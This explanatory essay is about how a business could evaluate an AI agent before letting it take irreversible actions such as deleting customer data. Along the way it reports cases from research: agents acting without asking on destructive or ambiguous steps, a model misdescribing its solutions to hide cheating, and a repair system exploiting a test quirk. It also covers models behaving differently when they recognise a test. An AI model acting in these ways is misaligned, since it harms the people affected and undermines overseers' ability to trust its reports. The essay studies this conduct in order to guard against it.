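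Irreversible actions could account for most of the expected harm even if they make up only 0.8% of all actions. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of its reversible and irreversible actions alike, and an irreversible failure again does 200 times as much harm as a reversible one. If a reversible failure does one unit of harm, the expected harm per action is 0.992 × 0.01, or about 0.010, from reversible failures and 0.008 × 0.01 × 200, or 0.016, from irreversible ones. Irreversible actions would then produce over 60% of the expected harm. With equal failure rates, they account for more than half of it whenever their failures are more than 124 times as harmful.

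The share of tasks that include an irreversible call is also higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If a task takes 50 calls and irreversible ones are spread evenly, about a third of tasks will include at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some owners will see almost none and others many. Even one can be enough to cause serious harm. The agent that erased PocketOS's live data did it in nine seconds, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

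The share may not stay at 0.8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* tracked 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Over the 16 months to February 2026, tools that act on outside systems, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads. The number of servers that let agents make payments grew from 46 to over 1,200 between January 2025 and January 2026, and many of these deal in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Downloads don't show how often agents use a tool, and most actions on outside systems are probably reversible, so these figures suggest that the 0.8% share is rising but don't measure by how much.

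### Scores from situations that people created

A shadow-mode log contains the deletions an agent proposed, but it may not show the effects of the agent's mistakes, because the agent always responds to the conversation that staff had. Suppose a customer has two orders, and the agent would have picked the wrong one at the third step. The staff member picks the right one, so the agent's fourth proposal responds to a conversation about the right order.

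The log records the third step as one mistake. In live use it might have led to ten. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a program that imitates a person. The later paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, states the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

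Here J(π) is the expected total cost when the program acts, J(π\*) is the expected total cost when the person acts, and T is the number of steps, each of which costs at most 1. The rate ε is how often the program would choose differently from the person in the situations the person encounters. Shadow mode measures this rate if the owner counts every departure from the staff's choice as an error.

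With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the owner would expect 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 errors on the person's path. On the program's own path, the worst-case bound is 50² × 0.01 = 25 errors. For example, suppose that while the person is in charge, the program gets the first step wrong half the time and every later step right. Its average error rate over 50 steps is still 1%. But when it acts for itself, a wrong first step leads to unfamiliar situations where it gets every later step wrong, so it makes 50 errors half the time, or 25 on average.

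If the errors are spread evenly, the result is less extreme. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a program that has the same chance of a first error at every step and errs at every step after that. With the same 1% chance and 50 steps, it would make about 11 errors on average. A program that recovers immediately from every mistake would make only 0.5, but all three programs would get the same score in shadow mode.

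The difference between them is whether the task can recover from a mistake, and Ross and colleagues include this in a second bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε.

In this version, ε is the error rate on the program's own path, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the person then takes over. If a mistake adds at most 2, the extra cost is at most 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1. If one mistake can ruin all 50 steps, u is 50 and the bound is 25 again.

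A reversible trial has an advantage here because the agent acts for itself, so the owner can measure ε on the path the agent takes. But the trial allows only actions staff can recover from, and these tend to have a small u. A wrongful deletion could have a much larger u. If the owner multiplies the error rate by the usual cost of fixing a mistake, the calculation again leaves out the barred actions.

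An imitator's shortfall relative to the person it copies needn't grow with the square of the number of steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses a common training method, which rewards the imitator for giving a high probability to each of the person's actions. It shows that if the person always does the same thing in the same situation and the program uses one policy throughout, the shortfall need grow only in proportion to the number of steps. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator do worse relative to the expert. This result is about training, and it doesn't help an owner who has only an error rate from shadow mode. Foster and colleagues agree that some tasks reach the earlier bound on what such a rate implies.

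### Recorded drives and steered drives

Developers of self-driving cars have compared scores from recorded and steered tests. In a recorded, or open-loop, test, the system receives data from a person's drive and proposes a path, but the car in the recording still follows the person's route. In a steered, or closed-loop, test, the system's choices move the car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that recorded tests can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover.

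*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for systems that had taken both kinds of test. The tests in which the systems steered ran in a simulator, so their results are only a guide to performance on real roads. The paper measures agreement between the two sets of scores by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the systems in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

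The traditional recorded score is the distance between the system's proposed path and the person's. A smaller distance is supposed to be better, so if distance perfectly predicted the steered score, their correlation would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven systems, although the scores they list give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure is clearly different from zero. UniAD, the system closest to the human path, had the second-worst steered score. Earlier researchers had shown how little the distance measures by matching the best systems on recorded drives with a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the road.

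NAVSIM, a newer recorded test, did much better. It checks whether the proposed path would hit anything or leave the drivable area, and also scores progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Its overall score had a correlation of 0.90 with the steered score across eight systems. Similarly, the shop owner could probably predict the agent's performance better by checking whether its proposals would have solved the customer's problem than by checking how closely they match what staff wrote.

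Even so, some systems ranked differently when they controlled the car. SafeDrive had the best score for avoiding collisions in the recorded test and came third overall, but it was fifth of the eight when it steered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. A car that is slightly slow for the four seconds of a recorded test loses few points, but on a whole route it may miss a green light, wait, fall behind and eventually run out of time. They offer this as a possible explanation, which their correlations can't confirm. The other cars in NAVSIM also keep to their recorded paths whatever the system does, so a system that cuts in too closely may not be penalized.

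NAVSIM's collision score alone correlated at only 0.45 with the steered score, compared with 0.83 for progress. The study didn't compare recorded collisions with steered collisions, so this doesn't show that one is a poor guide to the other. The steered score also rewards finishing the route, and all eight systems had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which left little difference to detect. Similarly, if every agent the shop owner considers avoids over 97% of serious mistakes in shadow mode, that score won't help much in choosing between them.

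Recorded tests may predict live performance more dependably between versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 result from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Within one family of models, failures while the model was steering fell predictably as its error on recorded drives fell, but the pattern did not hold across different designs. A shop might therefore trust shadow mode more when comparing last month's agent with this month's than when comparing two suppliers' agents. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one where the surroundings react. It also points out that recorded tests often penalise a system for choosing a different but equally good path, so a poor recorded score can be misleading too.

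### When nothing has gone wrong yet

An agent that acts for itself may still fail so rarely that the trial ends without a serious mistake. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The statistician James Hanley gave this rule in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet had a certain complication.

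The rule follows from one equation. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in those trials.

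If the agent closes 150 accounts in a month without a mistake, its error rate for closures could still be as high as 2%. After six such months and 900 closures, the upper bound falls to about 0.33%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the owner would need 3,000 closures without a mistake, which would take 20 months.

The bound is valid only if the cases are independent and alike. If the supplier replaces the model in the fourth month, the owner can't simply add the earlier closures to the later ones. The bound also depends on the owner hearing about failures. When a study reports no harm from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. A customer whose account the agent wrongly closed will probably complain, but one whose old invoices have disappeared may not notice until the next tax return.

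Each kind of action also needs its own count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule separately to groups such as men and women or different ages, because a drug that harmed nobody in a large trial may have been given to few elderly patients. If the shop's agent handled all 9,950 requests perfectly, the bound for all requests combined would be 0.03%, but the bound for closures would still be 2%.

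Deletions would take much longer to test. At 50 a month, the owner would need five years without a mistake to bring the bound down to one in a thousand. Six months without one would yield 300 deletions and a bound of 1%, which would still be useful. If deletions make up 0.5% of requests and each wrongful one causes a loss of 200 units, that bound would reduce the most that deletions could plausibly add to the expected loss from 1 unit per request to 0.01, about as much as all the reversible mistakes add.

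The agent makes no deletions in the reversible trial, so n is 0. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^0, which is 1 for any failure rate p below 100%, so the record sets no useful upper bound on p.

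## How agents and overseers behave when mistakes can be undone

The shop's agent has answered customers, issued refunds and closed accounts carefully for six months, but its record contains no deletions. If the owner concludes from this record that the agent would probably be careful with the deletion tool too, the owner is assuming that the agent, and the staff who watch it, would behave the same way if mistakes were permanent.

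### Trying again after a mistake

An agent that can undo a failed attempt can make another one. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that has a 70% chance of success on each try, and can undo its failures, will succeed within three tries 97.3% of the time, provided it always notices a failure. A permanent action allows only one try, so the same agent would fail 30% of the time instead of 2.7%. If the trial log lists only final results, the owner can't tell this agent from one that gets 97.3% right on the first try. On 600 permanent deletions a year, the first agent would make about 180 mistakes and the second about 16.

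Retries help less if the agent misses some of its failures. If each try has a 70% chance of success and the agent notices only 80% of its failures, allowing up to three tries raises the success rate to 90.8%. Retries don't help at all if the agent always handles the same 70% of requests correctly and always misunderstands the other 30%.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a system that repairs cloud services, the networks of programs behind large websites, without human help. One agent detects a fault, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. The system measures severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Before each repair, it records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system keeps the result only if severity is no higher than before.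 STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems in an emulated cloud, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also tested one version that made only one attempt and another that retried without first undoing the failed repair.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
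|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Most of the success came from being able to go back and start again. The full system could retry up to nine times. If each try had an independent 2-in-13 chance of success, ten tries would have solved about 81% of the problems. The actual 69% is roughly what repeated attempts would produce, though 13 problems are too few for a more exact comparison.

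Retrying also gives a system more chances to find a quirk in the test. In eight of the 18 problems in a second set, STRATUS found that it could simply restart the failing parts, because the artificial faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults.

A log can leave out problems that occur during a failed repair. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents see only 15 before and 15 after, but anyone using the service in between would have had more trouble than that record suggests. The shop's owner would get a similar record if the agent closed the wrong account, noticed, reopened it and closed the right one, and the log kept only the last step. The owner has to count first attempts to learn anything about permanent actions.

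An agent may also undo correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents falsely accused of a mistake rolled back or deleted work that was right. A gate that blocked destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72%. At the shop, a customer who wrongly insists that a refund went astray could trigger the same behaviour.

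A retry can do harm if the first attempt worked but the confirmation got lost. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures recovery separately from competence at the task, uses this kind of failure in its 12 final test workflows. One involves an urgent page to an engineer, which can't be recalled, and the system doesn't check for duplicates. An agent that retries without checking whether the first page went through will page the engineer twice. In the same way, an agent at the shop could pay a refund twice.

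Blocking irreversible actions can change how agents compare. In the *POLAR* experiments, Kang and colleagues blocked calls that had no adequate inverse. Without blocking, gpt-oss-120B had an average reward of 0.527 on the airline tasks and gemini-flash-lite had 0.370. With blocking, they had 0.453 and 0.478. The first model lost its clear lead, although the last two figures are too close to put the second model ahead. An owner who used a reversible trial to choose between two suppliers could therefore miss a real difference between them.

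### Whether the agent recognises a test

A reversible trial is a test, and an agent that recognises it as one may behave better or worse than usual. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) mention in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is assessing it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Twelve models were asked to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Some of this skill may come from recognising style, since which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. The models were also answering a direct question, so the results show whether they can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

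Models do seem to suspect that they are being tested more often than they used to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier models. A model may also notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

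It is less clear whether this awareness changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies that suggest it often doesn't. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

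Other results suggest that awareness of being tested does affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some forms of misconduct rose modestly and most other results changed little, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered a second explanation for the rise. Asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots people who want to misuse it, so suppressing the question would make it worse at spotting them in real use too.

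The largest reported change comes from a quick experiment in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and one very blunt line, and peralice calls the work tentative. Still, it suggests findings about earlier models may not hold for the latest ones.

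Anthropic's own figures for the same generation are hard to interpret. A judge model scored audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the help of readings of Mythos's internal activity. It linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Awareness could have made the model more cautious in all of those transcripts, or less cautious in all of them.

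The agent should find the shop's trial harder to recognise than most of these tests because the customers and orders are real. The owner can easily lose this advantage, for instance by telling the agent that it is on trial or that staff will reverse any mistakes.

### Care over permanent actions

An agent that is certain it is dealing with real customers could still take less care over a refund because staff can recover the money. Far fewer researchers have studied this response to reversibility than have studied how agents respond to being tested.

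The closest evidence comes from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026). In one of its tasks, the agent has to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, but its search displays only one reservation while reporting two matches. A careful agent would open the second reservation or ask which one the user means. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 36 models from before the newest generation went ahead in an average of 54% of runs. When the search listed both matches, they went ahead in 20%.

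Zhao and colleagues then repeated some of the tasks with 13 of these models. This time, the tool's description called the action reversible, and the models also had a tool to restore the record. Models that had held back now acted more often. Four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the request named one clear record before the ambiguous one. Three acted 29 to 38 points more often when the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match.

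Acting sooner is sensible if someone can correct any mistake that results. Zhao and colleagues' standard allows an agent to act on a doubtful assumption if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. But when the search reported a second match, 12 of the 13 models acted at least some of the time, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs where they acted.

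A reversible trial would overestimate how often models like these act on a guess when the action is permanent. Retrying biases the record in the opposite direction by making first attempts look better than they were. The owner can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because they depend on different things.

The experiment also changed the action, the tool's description and the availability of a restore tool all at once. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the newest models on the reversible version. After finding both of Sophia Silva's reservations, Claude Opus 5.5 asked which one to cancel and gave as one reason that "cancelling can't be undone". This hints that it might have cancelled one without asking if the cancellation could be undone, but a model's stated reason isn't always what drove its choice.

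Agents also don't consistently take more care when an action is permanent. In another variation, the action sent a record's details to a third party, and nobody could recall them afterward. When both matches were listed, the 36 models sent the details in about 44% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the original actions. Qwen3 Coder Next went from 18% to 98%. The original actions couldn't be undone either, so permanence can't explain the difference. Perhaps words such as "cancel" and "delete" sound more dangerous than "send". If so, how carefully an agent handles one permanent action is a poor guide to how it will handle another.

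*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to begin by making an archive copy of one file and end by permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. The model did both without asking, destroying the archive it had just made. In another case, a model tried to transfer $5 million as instructed and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. These examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they show that some agents don't treat an irreversible step as a reason to stop.

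### An experiment on reversibility alone

No published study appears to have varied only reversibility. The shop's owner could do so on an isolated copy, using two versions of the same deletion tool. One version's description would end with "staff can restore a deleted customer for 30 days", and the other's with "nobody can restore a deleted customer". Everything else, including the tool's name and the requests, would be the same. Neither version would let the agent restore anything itself, because retries would then affect the result.

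Some requests should contain traps, such as two customers with the same name, or a customer who wants only an old address removed. The owner would record the agent's first attempt at each request, what it looked up beforehand, whether it asked a question, and whether it refused a request it should have carried out. Recording refusals matters because an agent could avoid every wrongful deletion by never deleting anything. Mentioning a test in half of the runs of each version would separate the effect of reversibility from the effect of recognising a test.

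Suppose the agent wrongly deletes 10% of the time when staff can restore the data and 5% when they can't. The owner would need about 430 requests in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The shop would take 17 months to receive 860 deletion requests, but testers can write that many for the copy. The design's weakness is that the agent may not believe the sentence about permanence, especially if it works out that it is in a copy.

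### How closely people check

Staff may respond to reversibility too. A supervisor who can reopen an account in five minutes has less reason to study each closure than one approving a permanent deletion. If supervisors check less, the evidence suffers as well as the protection, because the owner counts only the mistakes that somebody notices. Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes every month, and staff catch 90% of them in the first month but only half by the sixth. The number of recorded mistakes will fall from 18 to 10, and the agent will seem to have improved when only the checking has changed.

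Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have kept paying attention, but more of them stepped in when something looked wrong instead of approving each step beforehand.

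That habit suits code, because programmers can usually go back to an earlier version, and it would suit the shop's refunds fairly well. It doesn't suit deletions, because the data are gone by the time something looks wrong. The figures can't show why the habits differ, however. Experienced users may be more relaxed because mistakes are easy to undo, because they have learned which jobs the agent does well, or because people who distrusted it stopped using it before they became experienced.

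Frequent approvals could have a similar effect. If the shop requires approval for refunds, closures and deletions, staff will have to review 1,000 proposals a month, of which only 50 will be deletions. Someone who has just approved 19 harmless proposals may well approve the twentieth out of habit. Clinicians have accepted bad advice from AI systems in live use, so human approval doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be caught. But staff may approve refunds with little scrutiny because they are saving their attention for deletions, and their record on refunds would then make them look more careless with deletions than they are.

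A model's good record can also make the person checking it less careful. When peralice first tested Fable 5.2, the model appeared to cheat almost never. An automatic grader had flagged some runs, but peralice skimmed them, read the model's account of what it had done, and suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. This is one person's experience, but peralice was looking for cheating. A busy shop supervisor usually isn't, and may be easier to mislead.

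Being able to undo mistakes helps less than it seems if nobody looks for them. Zhao and colleagues found that agents acted more freely when their actions could be undone, and mostly did not report their doubts. If staff also check less because actions can be undone, a wrong action may go uncorrected until it can no longer be reversed.

### Why good conduct might carry over

The owner could fairly reply that ordinary competence matters more than this suggests. Finding the right customer, reading the whole request and asking when something is unclear are the same skills whether the next step is a refund or a deletion. An agent that lacks them will get refunds wrong too, so one that handles refunds well has these skills and will also use them for deletions.

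Zhao and colleagues' results support this view for the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models opened the second record every time the search reported one, and never acted on a guess in those runs. They were just as reliable on a different task, in which the user wrongly says a folder is empty and the record shows one item in it. They still acted in nearly every run where the request was clear, so they weren't simply refusing to act. For gpt-oss-120b, an older model, raising the general reasoning-effort setting from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and cut wrongful actions from 95% to 3%.

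Earlier models were less consistent. Those that reliably acted on clear requests went ahead in 28% of runs when the search result contradicted the user's claim that a record was empty, and in 65% when a name was ambiguous. Someone who had seen them handle only the first kind of request would have greatly overestimated their care on the second. Because all these actions were irreversible, even the newest models' consistency shows only that their care carries over between tasks, not that it carries over from reversible actions to irreversible ones.

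Some faults affect both reversible and irreversible actions, so the owner can find them while mistakes can still be undone. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. The shop's look-up tool returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another. When the wrong customer came first, two of the newest models changed that customer's account in about one conversation in five. A shop with such a tool would probably discover the fault through misdirected refunds, long before it allowed agents to delete anything.

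Before relying on this argument, the owner would want the reversibility experiment to show similar first-attempt error rates in both versions, with enough runs to rule out a difference that matters. The result should hold for more than one kind of permanent action, since models treated cancelling and sending so differently, and it should hold when the agent has no reason to suspect a test. Across many agents, those that make the fewest mistakes on reversible actions should also make the fewest on permanent ones. If all this were true, six months of careful refunds and closures would be good evidence about deletions, at least for the skills that the jobs share.

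A competent agent may still take destructive actions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and better honesty in agent tasks, as one would expect if care were a general trait. But the card for Mythos 5, a more recent model, reports that it sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's readings of its internal activity indicate that it represents them as transgressive while taking them. An agent like that could find the right customer every time in a reversible trial, then erase a record once it had the deletion tool because that was the quickest way to finish the job.

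## Trial designs that reach irreversible actions

To find out whether the agent would erase a record just to finish a job quickly, an owner has to give it access to the deletion tool. Some trial designs add a human review or a delay before a deletion becomes permanent. Others let the agent permanently delete a few records that the shop can do without.

### Experts who judge each proposal

In the most cautious design, the agent can delete records, but only after an expert approves each deletion. The agent lists the exact records it wants to erase and explains why. If the expert approves, the agent runs the deletion itself, so the owner learns whether the agent's commands erase the records it listed. Shadow mode doesn't test this because staff do the deleting.

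Experts make mistakes too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI models and people extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the disagreements, the person was wrong and the model was right. The owner can estimate how many mistakes the experts miss by planting deliberately wrong proposals among the agent's. If the experts catch 16 of 20 planted mistakes and eight of the agent's own, the agent probably made about ten.

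An expert who sees only the information the agent gathered may miss what the agent failed to look for, such as a second customer with the same name. The log also contains outcomes only for approved deletions, because the ones the expert stopped never took effect. The owner worries most about the consequences of those stopped deletions.

### Delayed execution

The owner can instead let the agent delete data without approval but delay the deletion itself. When the agent gives the command, the system hides the data, notifies the customer, and erases the data after 30 days unless someone cancels. Until then, staff can restore it. If the tool's description doesn't mention the delay, the agent has no reason to be less careful because of it.

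This design measures only the mistakes that somebody notices before the deletion becomes final. Suppose half of all wrongful deletions come to light within 20 days, and the daily chance of discovery stays constant. A 14-day window then catches 38% of them and a 30-day window 65%. If the agent wrongly deletes 20 customers' data in a year, a 30-day window saves the data of 13. The other seven lose theirs, and an owner who counts only cancellations will think the agent made 13 mistakes. Checking a random ten of each month's 50 deletions while the data still exist would give a better estimate of how many mistakes the agent makes.

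Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that halt an agent or call in a person, especially for irreversible actions such as deleting data, sending messages and moving money. It warns that monitors can cost about as much as the agents, and that badly tuned ones may overwhelm staff or miss critical failures.

Delay doesn't suit every action. A customer who asks a question won't want to wait a day for the answer. When someone asks the shop to erase their data, keeping it longer leaves that person exposed to data theft. European law also generally gives a company one month to act on such a request, and a 30-day window would use up nearly all of it.

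### Copies checked against live results

An agent can delete things freely on an isolated copy, but the owner needs some reason to trust the results. One check is to run the same refunds on the copy and in the live shop. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong on the copy and 3% wrong live, so its error rate is 1.5 times as high live. If it gets 4% of deletions wrong on the copy, the owner might expect about 6% live, assuming the same ratio holds for deletions.

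Each time staff erase a customer's data in the live shop, testers can also check the copy by making the same deletion there and comparing what breaks. If the live deletion leaves an invoice without a customer and the copied one doesn't, the copy is a poor guide to what deletions do in the live shop. This checks how the shop's systems respond to a deletion, but not how customers respond or whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is working on a copy.

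Developers sometimes don't check whether a simulation matches the real system. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that recommends how to contain intruders on a computer network. Before isolating a machine, the system tries the step on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates web addresses. The evaluation covers the system's speed and its accuracy at detecting intruders, but it doesn't test whether the simulation correctly predicts what happens on the real network.

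### Approval loosened in stages

Once the experts have approved a few hundred deletions, the owner may want them to check fewer beforehand. They could check every deletion at first, then a random half, then a random tenth, and review the rest afterwards. The selection has to be random because checking only the requests that the agent marks as doubtful would miss the mistakes it makes with confidence. If the agent can see which requests need approval, comparing the two groups will show whether it makes more mistakes on the others.

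*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer path for agents that would order tests and send messages in pathology departments. Testers first check each component, then test the whole agent on simulated or separated data, deliberately introducing faults and interruptions. The agent then runs in silent mode on live cases. It moves to a real pilot only if it meets set criteria. In the pilot, the agent has limited powers, a person approves its actions, and staff have already tested a way to carry on without it. Full use comes last, and the department should consider validating the agent again after any change to its model, instructions or permissions.

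Ngo and colleagues suggest that a step people almost always approve may be ready for more automation. But a careless reviewer would also approve almost everything, and they warn that a click without real scrutiny is "theater". They recommend making refusal the default for important decisions. The owner would do better to relax an approval requirement only after someone else has rechecked a sample without knowing the first reviewer's decisions.

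### How often a careful learner has to ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Benjamin Plaut and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical result on how far an agent can reduce its requests for help. The agent learns in a single run with no resets, where some mistakes are permanent, and can ask a mentor what to do at any step.

The proof has three main assumptions. A mentor is always available. Similar situations call for similar actions, so if the learner copies what the mentor did in a nearby situation, the loss is at most a constant times the distance between the two. And the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting, where mistakes don't last. (For some families, the situations must also arise with a certain amount of randomness.)

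Let R(T) be the expected reward that the mentor would have earned over T steps minus what the learner earns, and let Q(T) be the number of times the learner asks. Plaut and colleagues give a method for which

R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0

as T grows. The learner's average reward catches up with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero. Roughly, the learner predicts what the mentor would do, and acts on the prediction only if it has seen the mentor do the same thing in a nearby situation. Otherwise it asks. It never has to try everything, because its standard is the mentor and not the best possible policy.

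The share of deletions the agent asks about can shrink very slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that Q(T) = T^0.9. Over the shop's 600 deletions a year, the agent would ask roughly 316 times, or 53% of the time. Over ten years, the share would still be about 42%. The guarantee also weakens when describing a situation takes more numbers.

The assumption about similarity is hard to meet in a shop. "Delete my old address" and "delete my account" have similar wording but very different effects, so an agent that judged similarity by wording would fail to ask for help when it should. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, shows that without learnability, a learner must in general either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

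### Pilots with capped losses

In a capped pilot, the agent permanently deletes records on its own, with no hold. The owner limits the loss by choosing which records the agent can delete, how many, and when the pilot must stop. For instance, the shop could include only accounts with no open orders and no invoices that the law still requires it to keep. Customers would have to agree to take part, which protects them but not someone who shares the account and was never asked.

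Suppose the pilot ends after 100 deletions, or as soon as staff find a second wrongful one. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the pilot has a 26% chance of stopping early. At 5% the chance is 96%, and at 10% it is over 99.9%. If the pilot reaches 100 deletions with no wrongful ones, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. With one wrongful deletion, the bound is about 4.7%.

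The rule caps the loss at two wrongful deletions only if staff discover each one before the agent makes the next. If staff take ten days to discover an error and the agent handles all 50 requests a month, it will make about 17 more deletions in that time. The owner should therefore space the deletions out or check each one the same day.

A pilot like this has no comparison group. Some customers complain even when a deletion is correct, so the owner also needs to know how often they complain when staff handle deletions. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend random assignment, where feasible, to judge whether an AI system improves outcomes. Where it isn't feasible, they suggest alternatives such as introducing the system at different sites at different times.

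When the owner would be content to leave a request to either the agent or the staff, the shop could toss a coin to decide who handles it. Each of these requests then has a 50% chance of going to the agent, which restores coverage. The difference between the two groups' average results estimates the effect of using the agent.

The trial covers only eligible deletion requests, so if 30 of the 50 monthly requests qualify, the other 20 have no chance of reaching the agent. With a loss of 200 units for each wrongful deletion, those 20 could raise the expected loss by as much as 0.4 units per customer request, compared with 1 unit when the trial covered no deletions. They are probably harder than the eligible requests, since the owner left them out for a reason. The experiment is also slow, because the shop would need 29 months to collect the 860 eligible requests needed to distinguish a 10% error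 rate from a 5% one.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. State and federal laws don't ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot is meant to help patients who struggle to get renewals because of cost or a shortage of doctors, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

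A prescription renewal is only partly reversible. A doctor can cancel the rest of the prescription but can't undo the effects of pills the patient has already taken. Refusing a renewal can also do permanent harm, for instance if a patient runs out of a blood thinner and has a stroke.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Most of the drugs are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, where a mistake could be serious. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

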